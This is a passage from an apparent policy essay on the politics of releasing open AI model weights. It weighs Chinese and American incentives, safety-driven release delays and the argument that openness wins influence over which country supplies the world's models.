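Beijing also has reasons to consider limits. A model that helps criminals break into American companies will help them break into Chinese ones. The government also loses control over what a model tells people once its weights are public. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions China censors. Companies that are starting to make money may also become less willing to publish their weights, as Meta did. The Chinese developer Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two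 weeks for safety reasons before publishing the weights.

The counterargument is that China would lose much of its influence if it stopped releasing open weights. American companies would have less reason to use Chinese models, and Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI would be eager to replace them with their own. China had announced no general ban on releasing weights by early December.

### What now supports openness

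When worries about model capabilities changed an actor's behaviour, that actor became more cautious. Meta wrote conditions for stopping a release, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. OpenAI and the Chinese companies became more open because they wanted users, and Washington did so because it wanted those users to depend on American models. None of the four actors became more open because of new evidence that publishing weights makes AI safer.

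Supporters, including the signatories of the July letter, still argue that openness is good for safety, and Hugging Face's experience gave them a better example than they had in 2023. But the argument that persuades governments is now mostly about which country will supply the world's models. Zuckerberg was already making a version of it in 2024. This helps Ng and LeCun for the moment, since it has kept American open models free of federal restrictions, but their own argument is different. LeCun wants a hospital in Lyon to have many models to choose from, wherever they come from, while the House chairmen want fewer people to use the Chinese ones.

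The argument from competition also sets no level of capability at which release should stop. The more powerful a model is, the more a government will want the world to use its own country's version, so the competitive case for release gets stronger as the danger of misuse grows. But the same reasoning could quickly become an argument against openness. In November 2024, before DeepSeek's success, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models. If Washington decided that American open models were helping China's army more than they were winning customers, it could favour closing them without changing its other views.
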